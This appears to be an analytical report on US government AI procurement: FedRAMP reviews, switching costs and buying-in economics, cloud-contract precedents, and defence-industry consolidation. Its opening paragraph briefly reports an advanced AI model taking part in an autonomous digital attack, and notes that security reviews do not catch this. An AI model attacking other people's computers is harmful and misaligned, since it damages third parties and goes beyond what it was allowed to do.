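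Updates widen the gap. Under the old rules, a company needed advance approval for a significant change to its service, which a software trade group said in 2023 took 4 to 12 months. FedRAMP now lets companies notify customers instead. That is sensible for most software, and agencies would otherwise be stuck with outdated models, but an update to a chatbot may change the model itself. OpenAI's April approval came with GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that by August the company was offering GPT-5.6 through the approved version of ChatGPT. This was weeks after one of its advanced models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack. An AI that attacks other people's computers is a security problem, but a review of how OpenAI stores customer data isn't designed to find it.

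### How Microsoft's government cloud got approved

Even on security, its own subject, FedRAMP has approved a product that its reviewers doubted. The product, GCC High, is a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reconstructed the review from internal records and interviews.

The Justice Department approved GCC High in early 2020 and started using it. That spring, FedRAMP's staff began their own review and asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where it encrypted data moving between servers. For three years they got only partial answers. In October 2023, after 480 hours of work, the programme's interim director ended the review and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected, and a new director reopened the review in 2024. The new team could examine only two of the product's many services.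 It found fundamental problems, including in how promptly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High on December 26, 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

According to the team's summary, the reason was that refusing would affect agencies already using the product. Microsoft disputes much of the rest, saying that it provided comprehensive documentation and never received the team's findings. Its main contact for the review argued that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams it wanted, and he may have been right about that. But if agencies' reliance on a product is a reason to approve it, the incumbent has an advantage that a better-documented rival can't match. FedRAMP would probably have turned down a newcomer with the same gaps and no users.

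The AI deals repeat part of this pattern, since agencies were using Grok before xAI had FedRAMP approval. A chatbot on a 42-cent licence is much easier to remove than an email system, so the pressure on reviewers should be weaker, at least for now. The earlier case also supports quick reviews, because FedRAMP took almost five years to decide and the product spread across the government in the meantime. A refusal in the first few months would have affected far fewer agencies.

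The company under review chooses and pays its outside assessors. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms Microsoft hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies this and stands by its recommendation, and Coalfire declined to answer questions. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, which suggests that it did not fully trust their official reports. GSA says that paying assessors this way creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards.

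### Can automation give both speed and scrutiny?

FedRAMP now has fewer people to catch what an assessor leaves out. ProPublica reported that the programme had a budget of $10 million a year, the lowest in a decade, and roughly two dozen staff after cuts by the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. FedRAMP also cites the earlier end of temporary pandemic-era funding. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp. In an essay applying the Microsoft case to AI, a ProPublica reporter argued that agencies are again largely vetting products themselves, often without the staff to do it.

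GSA argues that better methods make up for the smaller team. Its deputy administrator said in August 2025 that automated validation cuts the timeline from months to weeks and gives "a deeper understanding" of a company's security choices. GSA has a good argument, since a yearly report can be out of date the day after someone signs it, while an automated check can run continuously. A live test of encryption might also have settled part of the GCC High dispute much sooner than a request for drawings did.

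The published evidence is thin, however, and comes from the programme itself. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concluded that the new indicators improved confidence and overall security, but it gave no measurements to support this. It also reported that submissions ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing". FedRAMP received 26 complete packages and finished reviewing 13 of them in that phase, and its figures for the fiscal year show 13 approvals under 20x. If those are the same 13, no completed review ended in a refusal. Staff may have sent weak packages back for more work instead of rejecting them, which would be reasonable in a pilot. But these figures don't show whether a team this small, working this fast, would turn down a product that agencies were eager to use.

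## Why would an early government sale give a lasting advantage?

An early sale gives a supplier a lasting advantage only if it changes the next purchase. Economists have mostly studied how this happens when the buyer faces high switching costs, and *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) surveys that work. But an early government sale can also help a supplier win agencies that have never bought from it, which the theory of switching costs explains less well.

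### What carries over from the first sale

A buyer faces a switching cost when changing suppliers would mean repeating an investment that works only with the current one. An agency that changes AI provider may have to retrain staff, approve another product and rewrite the software that sends work to the model. Some of these costs, such as training, come up only once, because an employee who has learned to use two chatbots can then move between them freely. Others, such as the cost of moving thousands of accounts and files, recur with every switch, including a switch back. Paying once to train staff on a second product can therefore improve an agency's bargaining position for years.

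In a 1993 study described by Farrell and Klemperer, Greenstein found that US federal agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to buy again from their existing supplier, even after controlling for other reasons why the two might have suited each other. Greenstein suggested that switching costs were an important cause. Mainframes were probably an extreme case, since changing maker often meant rewriting an agency's programs.

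The supplier also learns which tasks staff use the product for, where it fails, and what worries the agency's lawyers and security officers. If this makes the product better, the supplier's later wins come from having a better product, not from entrenchment, though rivals may still have a complaint if they never had the same chance to learn. For AI the effect is probably smaller than it sounds, at least for products that came through FedRAMP's priority lane, because the lane's data separation rule generally prevents a model adapted to one agency from improving the product sold to others. The adapted model does still give that agency a reason to stay with the supplier.

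Reusable security approvals work differently, because they help the supplier with agencies that have no history with it. Suppose, for illustration, that getting approved costs a company $2 million. That is $2,000 per user if the company sells to one agency with 1,000 users, and $20 per user if it sells to 100 agencies of that size. A company with an approval can offer the next agency a price that a company without one can't match, even if their models are equally good. It matters little that the supplier pays for the approval rather than the agency. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, the buyer pays the same total whichever side bears the cost of starting a new relationship. The advantage lasts only until the rival gets its own approval, so its value depends on what other advantages the supplier can build before then.

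An early contract also builds a reputation. Officials can't fully judge a product before using it, so they look at who else has bought it. That is sensible if the earlier buyer chose carefully and was happy with the result, but less so if the buyer was in a hurry and chose from a short list. The priority lane's demand test shows how relying on other agencies can become less sensible, since it counted their interest whether or not they had compared the product with alternatives.

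The last mechanism is integration. Once an agency has connected a model to its records, tested its instructions on that model and given automated agents permission to act through it, a replacement has to work with all of this. This is another switching cost. Outside companies also build add-ons for whichever product has the most users, and those add-ons attract new agencies as well as keeping existing ones, which economists call an indirect network effect. Farrell and Klemperer argue that early buyers' preferences count for more than later buyers' in such markets, because later buyers inherit a market that the early ones have shaped. If the early buyers are the few offices that could buy quickly, their needs may determine what everyone else uses.

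### A two-year price example

In the simplest version of the theory, a cheap first year followed by an expensive renewal costs the buyer nothing extra overall, even though it looks like a trap. The numbers below are illustrative, and the reasoning follows Farrell and Klemperer's two-period model, adjusted because money next year is worth less than money today.

Two suppliers can each serve a user for $200 a year. An agency needs the service for two years, but the contract sets only the first year's price. After a year, switching suppliers would cost the agency $150 per user. A dollar next year is worth 90 cents today.

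In the second year, the rival offers $200, which is its cost. Switching would cost the agency $350 in all, so the incumbent can charge just under $350 and keep the customer. That gives the incumbent a profit of $150, worth $135 today. Both suppliers expect this profit, so in the first year each will accept a loss of up to $135 to get it, and they undercut each other until the price reaches $65. The agency pays $65 now and $350 next year, which is worth $315 today, for a total of $380. Without switching costs, it would have paid $200 each year, which is also worth $380 today.

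Competition between far-sighted suppliers protects even an agency that considers only this year's price.

The protection fails if the first price can't fall far enough. With switching costs of $250, the renewal price would be $450, and the suppliers would have to pay the agency $25 in the first year to give back all of the later profit. They could in theory do this, but Farrell and Klemperer point out that very low introductory prices can attract customers who leave as soon as the offer ends. If the first-year price stops at zero, the agency's total rises to $405 and the winner keeps the extra $25.

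It also fails if rivals can't afford the same loss. Suppose the switching cost is $150 again but the only rival can lose no more than $50 per user in the first year. The rival can't bid below $150, so the winner has no reason to go much lower. The agency pays about $150 and then $350, or $465 in total.

| Situation (illustrative) | First year | Renewal | Total in today's money |
|---|---|---|---|
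| No switching costs | $200 | $200 | $380 |
| $150 switching cost, open rivalry | $65 | $350 | $380 |
| $250 switching cost, price can't go below zero | $0 | $450 | $405 |
| $150 switching cost, rival can lose only $50 | $150 | $350 | $465 |
| $150 switching cost, one eligible supplier that charges its cost at first | $200 | $350 | $515 |

So a low first price is harmless only if entry was open and rivals could afford to match it. Fast-track purchasing through a catalogue, a priority approval or a prototype agreement limits who can compete in the first year, when competition is most needed. The table's worst case, in the last row, still assumes that a rival can sell to the agency in the second year. If no rival has approval by then, the supplier can raise the renewal price above $350, up to the most the agency is willing to pay.

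Google and a heavily funded AI developer can both afford large losses, so competition between just the two of them might return most of the later profit to the agency. A smaller company with an equally good model could still lose the contract because it couldn't finance the first year.

Even if new suppliers can enter the market, a cheap first year may lead agencies to buy for people who hardly need the product, and an expensive renewal may lead them to cut off people who do need it. Klemperer showed in 1987 that this pricing leads to too many sales early and too few later. A supplier can also take its later profit by lowering quality instead of raising the price, for instance by answering support calls slowly.

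A government-wide price agreement roughly requires a supplier to charge old and new customers the same price. A supplier with many locked-in agencies would lose revenue from all of them if it cut its price to win one more, so it tends to keep the price up and leave new agencies to smaller rivals. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that a company can enter such a market fairly easily on a small scale, by selling to buyers who aren't attached to a supplier, but has trouble taking customers from incumbents. Large economies of scale can reverse this and let the biggest firm take the whole market. Frontier AI may well be such an exception because its fixed costs are enormous.

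On balance, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices and profits. They wrote in 2006 that they knew of no convincing real-world evidence about profits, only a supportive laboratory experiment. The theory is better for identifying the conditions for harm than for predicting its size.

### Why US rules warn against buying-in

The strategy in the example is buying-in, which FAR section 3.501 defines as bidding below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later, either by raising the contract amount after the award or by winning follow-on contracts at artificially high prices. The rewritten text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps the section.

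The example helps explain the regulation's two reasons for concern, reduced competition and poor performance. A bidder that expects to overcharge later can beat a more efficient company that bids its real costs, and a supplier that loses money on every user has a reason to spend less on them.

The FAR does not forbid low bids, but it tells officials to make sure that suppliers don't recover their losses through contract changes or through follow-on contracts subject to cost analysis. It also tells them to get price commitments for as much of the programme as is practical, through either a multiyear contract or options with preset prices. In the example, an agency that made both suppliers bid for the two years together would pay $380 whether the switching cost was $150 or $250. Neither supplier would need a negative price, because it could charge $200 each year.

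The first safeguard probably does little for AI, because officials without a supplier's cost data would struggle to tell whether a renewal price includes last year's losses. Whether a low offer counts as buying-in also depends on what the supplier expected, and a company may make one for other reasons, such as publicity. The Pentagon's prototype agreements are a larger gap, because they fall outside most FAR rules and can combine a cheap first sale with a second one protected from competition.

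GSA (2026) announced a price commitment, a 27-month discount on ChatGPT to follow its $1 offer. This comes closer to what the FAR recommends, although the $1 year came first. But a price commitment doesn't guarantee quality, because "ChatGPT" may mean a different model by the end of those 27 months. A contract that fixes the price per unit of text also doesn't fix how much text a task will take.

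### What happened in Italy when officials had more freedom

Fast-track purchasing usually gives officials more say over who may compete. Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, used a large database of Italian public works to study how officials use that freedom. Italian law required an open auction for almost all projects above a threshold value. Below it, officials could more easily hold a restricted auction and choose whom to invite. Projects just below and just above the threshold should be much alike, so a sudden difference between them is probably an effect of the rule.

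This comparison fails if officials adjust a project's value to get it under the threshold. The researchers found signs of this in road works, so they excluded those projects and kept construction projects that showed no sign of it.

They reported on VoxEU, a site where economists write about their research, that more discretion significantly increased the chance that the same company would repeatedly win contracts from the same public buyer. Their summary gives no figure for the increase, so it supports the direction of the effect but not a claim that the effect was large.

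Discretion mostly did not hurt performance. In the main sample, it had no effect on the number of bidders, the discount they offered, how long the work took or how much the price rose afterwards. There was some evidence of longer delays, but it wasn't robust. Among projects closest to the threshold, the work finished sooner, winners tended to be larger companies, fewer firms bid and costs were no worse. These results don't measure the quality of the buildings.

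Good performance, and not just favouritism, may explain why the same companies kept winning. In a separate comparison, the researchers found that past winners who were chosen again finished their current work faster, and that companies with better records were more likely to win other auctions. They concluded that productive relationships may outweigh corrupt ones in their sample, but warned that this might not hold in countries with lighter regulation than Italy.

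Other Italian studies disagree about how harmful it is to give procurement officials more discretion. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio and colleagues, 2018) examined municipal works from 2009 to 2013, a period in which a reform gave officials more discretion. More contracts went to companies with a local politician among their managers or shareholders, and the winners were less productive. These effects were concentrated in lower-quality procurement offices. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues concluded that Italian officials use discretion too little, because its potential benefits are high and the added corruption is modest. Together, the studies suggest that discretion helps competent offices and hurts weak ones. That is a concern for AI purchasing, because many agencies have little experience judging what they are buying.

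Construction involves little lock-in, since a town can hire a different builder for its next school at little extra cost. The Italian results therefore suggest that discretion alone can produce repeat winners, without switching costs. An agency that depends on its AI provider has a further reason to return, whether or not the provider performs well.

### Why AI models may be easier to replace

Language models lack some of the features that tied buyers to mainframes. A model takes in text and usually returns text, and the main providers let other software call their models in similar ways. An agency can therefore put a thin layer of software between its applications and the model, then change the model. GSA's USAi platform does something like this for staff. Farrell and Klemperer explain that compatibility between products generally increases competition and removes much of the benefit of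 a large customer base. They expect large companies to resist compatibility for that reason, so agencies can't count on providers to keep switching easy.

If a common interface cut the switching cost in the example from $150 to $30, the incumbent could charge only $230 at renewal. Open competition would push the first-year price to $173, so the total would still be $380. Agencies would gain most when the supplier had faced no competition in the first year, because it could add only $30 to its cost at renewal instead of $150.

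Agencies can also use several models at once. An agency that already has a second provider approved and in use can move work to it in stages, and the first provider knows this when it sets its renewal price. That protection requires a second round of training and administration. Frequent new releases also make switching easier. An agency should retest its workflows when its current provider replaces a model, and it can then run a rival's model through the same tests at relatively little cost.

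All this makes the model easy to replace, but the product around it may not be. Saved projects, instructions written for one model, connections to agency records and agents with permission to act are harder to move. A common interface also tends to support only the features that models share, so an agency that wants one provider's special tools may bypass it.

Habit is even harder to design away. In FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, argued that the discounted deals may not technically tie agencies to one product, but that "behavioral lock-in" already exists. She said that most people stay with what they have because migrating is such a pain, and that she would weep if she lost a Claude account full of projects. This is an expert's judgment, not a measurement, and it seems at odds with the low average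 use on the Pentagon's portal. Both could be true if a minority of heavy users depend on a tool that most of their colleagues rarely open. Those heavy users are probably also the people an agency would ask whether to renew.

An agency also gains little from interchangeable models if it may legally use only one. A developer may be able to change the model behind a common interface quickly, but Pentagon staff waited almost nine months for a second chatbot on GenAI.mil.

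## What did government purchases of cloud services show about lock-in?

Most of the AI deals are too new to show how agencies will behave once the discounts end. The closest older example is cloud services, meaning storage, computing power and software that a company runs in its own data centres and rents out. Governments have bought these in bulk for more than a decade, often through the same kinds of shortcut they now use for AI, and some of the deals have come up for renewal.

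### Microsoft's free upgrades

In late 2020, the SolarWinds attack came to light. Russian hackers had stolen data from several US agencies, partly by exploiting a flaw in a Microsoft product. Many federal employees had Microsoft's G3 licence, which lacked the company's advanced security tools. The G5 licence included them but cost nearly 60% more. The White House wanted Microsoft to add the tools to existing licences. Microsoft wouldn't give them away permanently, but in August 2021 its chief executive promised the government $150 million in technical services. Microsoft also offered agencies the G5 security tools free for up to a year and consultants to install them. ProPublica reconstructed what happened next, largely from interviews with eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer.

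Procurement law generally bars gifts from contractors. Microsoft provided the consultants under an exemption dating from 1947, which lets an agency accept free services if the donor waives payment in writing beforehand. It treated the software as a "100% discount" on contracts that agencies already had. Neither arrangement required a new competition. Only a company with an existing contract can discount it to zero, so such discounts favour incumbents even if nobody intends them to.

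The consultants probably mattered more than the price. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered agencies a free year of a single security tool, and fewer took it up than the company had hoped. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesman, explained that people don't use a free product if installing it and retraining staff is too much trouble. Under the new offer, consultants worked inside the agencies and handled the installation and training. A Microsoft vice president asked sales staff to forecast which defence customers would be paying once the free period ended.

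According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, started paying for the G5 when its agreement came up for renewal in 2022 or 2023. The department had resisted the upgrade for years because of the cost. Sondhi said that many civilian agencies upgraded too. ProPublica wrote that the trials unlocked billions of dollars in future sales, but it gave no total for what agencies have paid.

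Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to drop rival security products, saying the G5 made them redundant. Executives at two security companies, Trellix and Proofpoint, said their companies lost federal business as a result. Sondhi, who now works for Trellix, estimated that an upgrade could displace half a dozen or more suppliers. Agencies with the full bundle had less reason to invite bids for security products later, which Microsoft's staff called "taking opportunities off the street".

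James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the free software may have broken the rule against gifts from contractors, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Christopher Sagers, an antitrust scholar, thought Microsoft might have illegally excluded competitors by making its product hard to remove before any competition took place. Nobody appears to have tested either argument in court.

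Microsoft says it was answering an urgent White House request, that agencies were free to use other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because the upgrades worked well. It first told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer for antitrust problems, but withdrew that claim after Tim Wu, the adviser it had spoken to, said he had approved nothing. The Pentagon said it had tested several suppliers' products but would not say which.

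The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, collected public comments on cloud companies' practices in 2023. A coalition backed by Google and Amazon raised similar complaints about Microsoft. An FTC (2025) staff report then examined a separate question, the partnerships between the largest cloud companies and AI developers. The FTC does not appear to have announced any action over the 2021 offer. Woollacott (2026), in *Businesses are being steered to Azure by financial penalties*, reported an October survey in which US technology leaders said they chose Azure, Microsoft's cloud, mainly to avoid fees, and called for regulators to step in.

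The 100% renewal rate that salespeople reported does not prove lock-in. Agencies had just suffered a serious attack, and a presidential order in May 2021 told them to strengthen their defences, so some would have bought the upgrade without a free year. The figure also leaves out any customers that turned the offer down, and nobody has published how many did.

A later purchase is better evidence because the buyer itself cited switching costs, though it is only one order. In 2024 DISA, the Pentagon's IT agency, placed a $5.2 million order for new IT services directly with Microsoft instead of letting other companies compete. According to a document that ProPublica obtained, the agency justified this by saying that switching "would result in additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts". Because DISA didn't seek other bids, there is no way to know whether a rival would have made a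 better offer.

In the switching-cost theory, a giveaway does little harm if rivals can afford to match it. Sondhi said no other company had the capital to absorb the cost until the first bill. That was probably true of the security firms, but not of Amazon or Google. Those two lacked the office software that agencies already ran, to which Microsoft could attach its free tools.

### From one Pentagon cloud supplier to four

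The Pentagon originally wanted to buy cloud services for the whole department from one company, under a contract called JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure) worth up to $10 billion. In June 2019 the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, said that further delays would harm troops, according to Eversden (2019), in *Massive Pentagon cloud contract could be awarded soon*. The Pentagon chose Microsoft that October, Amazon challenged the decision in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Choosing a single supplier is supposed to be quick, but it also gives losing bidders a strong reason to sue.

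The replacement is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), awarded in December 2022 to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). The four companies compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Each was guaranteed only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. A contract with no fixed quantity needs some minimum purchase, since otherwise the government would have promised nothing. The four guarantees total $400,000, less than 0.005% of the ceiling.

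Orders have since grown to a large fraction of the ceiling:

| When | Total orders under JWCC |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | $200 million, from 13 orders |
| Early 2024 | $621 million, from more than 47 orders |
| During 2025 | $2.7 billion |
| End of fiscal year 2025 | More than $3.9 billion |

The last figure comes from Perez, a reporter for the government technology site MeriTalk, and equals about 43% of the ceiling. These totals measure orders rather than payments. A Pentagon spokesman described the $621 million as a "total lifecycle amount", meaning the value of the orders over their full term.

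The Pentagon has not published how the orders divide between the four companies. In 2024 its spokesman declined to give even the number of orders each had received, citing operational security and competitive sensitivity. In MeriTalk (2025), a senior Pentagon official broke the $2.7 billion down by secrecy level but not by company; about half was for unclassified work. Smith (2026) reported in *Navy's Neptune Awards Four JWCC Cloud Task Orders* that a Navy office gave orders to all four. That shows the Navy wanted access to every supplier, but it could still send nearly all its work to one.

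Even the full breakdown would not settle which companies the Pentagon depends on. JWCC was at first required only for top-secret work, and the official said he knew there was "a lot more out there" under other contracts.

The switch to JWCC did threaten one group of incumbents, the resellers and integrators through which the Pentagon had been buying much of its cloud capacity. Dell earned $1.6 billion from this business over five fiscal years, and Carahsoft earned $1 billion. Axelrod, in *New Pentagon Cloud Program Will Eat Into Vendors’ Revenue*, expected the new contract to cut into those sales because the four winners would sell directly. This was a forecast, and the later figures may differ. The switch is still a useful example of officials removing an incumbent's advantage by changing how they buy, though replacing a reseller is much easier than replacing the cloud that holds the data.

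The same contract kept new cloud companies from competing for its orders, even if their products were excellent and the Pentagon's switching costs were low. JWCC has a three-year base period and two option years, so it could run to December 2027, and officials said in 2022 that no company could join partway through.

DISA is now replacing it. The agency wants to expand beyond the four current suppliers, according to *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle* (Wakeman, 2026). Offers for the main contract, which has a ceiling of $21.6 billion and a ten-year ordering period, were due on October 6, 2026, according to *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ* (Edwards, 2026). Any US-based "hyperscale" provider, meaning one with a very large network of data centres, may bid, but few companies outside the current four are that big. DISA does not appear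 to have named the winners yet.

The new contract requires suppliers to support moving data and applications out of their clouds in standardised formats. This addresses a problem that remains even with four suppliers, because an office that has put its records and software on one company's cloud still has to pay to move them. JWCC's orders show that the Pentagon can buy new work from several suppliers, but not that any office has moved existing work from one to another.

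### Britain's open catalogue

Britain tried to open the market much earlier. In 2012 the government launched G-Cloud, a catalogue from which public bodies can buy cloud services without each running a full tender. Ministers hoped it would bring in smaller suppliers and weaken the hold of a few large IT companies.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, later examined the whole cloud market. Its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) found that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each had 30% to 40% of the market for basic cloud infrastructure in 2024, while Google had 5% to 10%. Microsoft and AWS also appeared to be the largest suppliers to the public sector, which the CMA considered consistent with their position in the overall market. Its summary gave no separate public-sector shares.

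G-Cloud did not produce a public market with different leaders. It may still have helped small companies that sell software or advice, and the large suppliers might have done even better without it. A small supplier's sale can also bring revenue to a large one, because many independent software companies run their products on large suppliers' infrastructure.

The CMA found that less than 1% of cloud customers change provider each year. It also identified barriers that would keep unhappy customers from leaving, although a low switching rate alone could just mean that customers are happy. Providers charged egress fees for moving data to another cloud. Their services differed enough that customers had to rework software and retrain staff to switch. Many customers thought switching was not worth it.

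It found a separate problem with Microsoft's licences. Companies often want to run Microsoft products, such as its server software and databases, on whichever cloud they use. Microsoft charged AWS and Google more for some of these products than it charged some of its own cloud customers. A rival could therefore run its data centres just as efficiently and still lose on price, which protects Microsoft as well as an exit fee does.

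The CMA was less worried about free credits, which cloud companies give to attract customers. It accepted that smaller firms might be unable to match them, but did not think the credits were harming competition yet. It warned that this could change if they grew. This suggests that not every cheap introductory offer locks customers in. The American offer of 2021 came with months of installation work, which credits usually don't.

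Both companies criticised the report, according to IT Pro's *‘Misses the mark’*. The inquiry group had recommended investigating both of them under a newer law that lets the CMA impose binding rules on a company with "strategic market status". The CMA's board chose a milder course for cloud services. In the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), it accepted voluntary changes from AWS and Microsoft:

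- Customers who leave, or who move even one service elsewhere, pay no exit fees for at least 180 days. Microsoft had previously allowed 60 days and AWS 90.
- Customers who use several clouds at once pay no more than cost to move data between them.
- The two companies will connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

Kirkwood (2026) pointed out in *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* that accepting voluntary commitments departed from the inquiry's own recommendation. Mark Boost, who runs a smaller British cloud company, doubted that voluntary arrangements would have any real effect, IT Pro reported in *Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*. Boost competes with Microsoft and Amazon, but the CMA also said that the effect of the changes remained to be seen, and in October 2026 it concluded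 that the companies could do more. Nobody has yet published a switching rate from after the change, so it is unclear how many customers the fees had been holding back.

The CMA saw no material progress on licences, and in May 2026 it opened a formal investigation of Microsoft's business software. On October 16 it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status. The proposal covers desktop and server operating systems, office software, databases and security software, the kind of product Microsoft gave US agencies in 2021. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) sets a deadline of February 13, 2027 for the final ruling.

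Microsoft is also the largest AI supplier to the British public sector by contract value. *Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) puts its contracts at over £1 billion since 2018, nearly three times the total for Palantir, the next largest. One of the 17 people interviewed for the paper, all of whom work on public-sector AI, said that councils were "at the mercy of vendors to an extent" when they wanted changes to a product. The £1 billion is the value of contracts rather than actual spending, and some of it must predate modern chatbots. It is weak evidence about who is winning the market for frontier AI, but it suggests that public bodies often buy AI from a company they already use.

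### Which parts carry over to AI models?

Stored data creates much less lock-in with AI models than with cloud services. A cloud company holds its customers' records, so the exit fee grows as they store more. An agency can use a model and keep its records elsewhere. If each prompt and answer on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, took up 10 kilobytes, 100 million of them would total one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The portal handled fewer than 100 million in its first five months. Uploaded documents would add to this, but an exit fee is unlikely to keep an agency with a chatbot it wants to leave.

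Stored data can still influence which model an agency picks. If its records are in Microsoft's cloud, sending them to a model hosted elsewhere may mean paying Microsoft's exit fees and doing extra security work, so it is simpler to use a model Microsoft already hosts. The CMA found in 2025 that AI played only a small part in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected this to grow. It did not measure how customers' existing cloud affects their choice of AI, which seems more likely to matter for agencies that chose their clouds years ago.

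Bundled licences carry over from cloud services to AI almost unchanged. Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Copilot, alongside its office software. Its salespeople could tell an agency that paying for ChatGPT as well would be a waste, just as they once did with rival security products. The CMA plans to look into whether other AI providers can compete with Copilot on equal terms, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*. Bundling would not necessarily protect the companies that sold frontier AI to the government first. It is more of a threat than an advantage to OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which have no office suite with anything like Microsoft's reach. Google is better placed because it sells both frontier AI and office software.

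Installation work also affects lock-in with AI. A $1 chatbot licence with no further help looks more like the free security tool that few agencies took up in 2021 than the later offer that included consultants. Lock-in becomes much more likely if a supplier's engineers spend a year connecting the model to an agency's case files.

AI may also weaken the technical barriers to switching. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce, at least somewhat, the engineering work needed to change clouds, and the same tools could help an agency rewrite software it built around one model. AWS and Microsoft have both adopted shared standards for connecting AI agents to their services.

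Permissions may be harder to move. Cloud customers use identity and access controls to decide which people and programs can open which systems, and these controls differ between providers. The CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records a call for evidence on the subject in November. An agent that files forms or changes records needs many more permissions than a chatbot that only answers questions, and officials would have to grant and check them again for a replacement. An agency that can easily change chatbots today could therefore find it much harder to switch once it relies on agents.

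## What does defence purchasing show about newcomers and incumbents?

Military buying has a longer record than cloud buying, and the evidence on competition is mixed. Most of the large American weapons makers of 1990 have since merged into a few companies or left the business. But the Pentagon has also used looser buying methods to attract companies that had never sold to it, and some of those companies have become very large suppliers.

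### From 51 prime contractors to five

The law firm Clifford Chance's *Department of Defense Releases Report on State of Competition* (2022), citing the department's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), reports that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors fell from 51 in 1990 to five in 2015: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. A prime contractor deals with the Pentagon directly instead of working for another supplier. Over about three decades, the number of tactical missile suppliers fell from 13 to 3 and the number of fixed-wing aircraft makers from 8 to 3, according to a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *What's missing from analysis of competition in the defense industry?* (2022).

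Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement*, found that the Pentagon's five biggest contractors won 31% of its contract money in 2000, up from 22% in 1990. Other companies still won more than two-thirds of the money.

The usual explanation for the defence industry's mergers is a 1993 dinner, known as the "last supper", at which the deputy defence secretary, William Perry, urged executives to merge because budgets were about to shrink. *The Myths of the Last Supper* (2025), a Vanderbilt paper, disputes that the industry would have stayed the same without this push, and also blames other trends and choices. Fast purchasing is not the cause in either account. The mergers are more useful as evidence of how having few suppliers affects later purchases.

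Carril and Duggan studied how mergers affected Pentagon purchasing, using records of 4.3 million contract actions from 1985 to 2001, sorted into 97 product markets. The same merger can greatly reduce competition in one market and barely affect another, so they compared markets. Before Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta in 1995, the two had 22% and 5% of the market for guided missiles, so the merger removed a rival. In the category that includes guns, Martin Marietta had 21% and Lockheed almost nothing. If purchasing changed more in missiles than in guns, the merger is a more likely cause than something that affected every market, such as falling budgets.

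Carril and Duggan measured concentration by squaring each supplier's market share and adding up the results. If two companies with 10% each merge, their contribution to this index rises from 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 to 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, an increase of 0.02. They estimated that an increase of this size raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by about 7 percentage points, from an average of 42%. They also estimated that it moved about 5% of the money from fixed-price contracts to cost-plus contracts, in which the government pays the supplier's costs and a fee on top. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that regulators had blocked, and found no such change in the markets it would have affected.

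Costs did not clearly rise. Total spending fell in the more concentrated markets relative to the others. Among 194 major weapons programmes, those run by companies that had merged cost 1% to 2% more than the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Carril and Duggan think the Pentagon's power as the main and sometimes only buyer kept suppliers from exploiting their position.

This is limited evidence about prices. The contract records don't show how many items the Pentagon bought, so lower spending could mean fewer missiles rather than cheaper ones. Comparing merged companies with their rivals would also miss the effect if the mergers let every company charge more. Carril and Duggan accept this second point, but saw no large increase in either group.

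The Pentagon has less of this power over AI companies. The money it committed when it signed its 2025 prototype agreement with OpenAI was a tiny fraction of the company's revenue, so a threat to buy elsewhere would put little pressure on the company. Competition for private customers may hold prices down instead, at least for products that the government buys in the same form as everyone else.

Across the whole federal government, the number of contractors fell 3% in fiscal year 2025, and companies with under $50 million in annual contracts received 6% less money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Contractor Giants Dominate, Tier of Small Firms Shrinks* (2026). These declines coincided with both the push for faster buying and broad cuts to federal spending, and one year of totals isn't enough to separate their effects.

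### Letting companies propose what to build

The best evidence that looser buying helps newcomers comes from the US Air Force's Small Business Innovation Research programme, which pays small companies to develop early ideas. Traditionally the Air Force named the technology it wanted, often in great detail. For example, one contest asked for a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. In May 2018 the Air Force added "Open" contests, in which a company could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need, and kept running the older "Conventional" ones.

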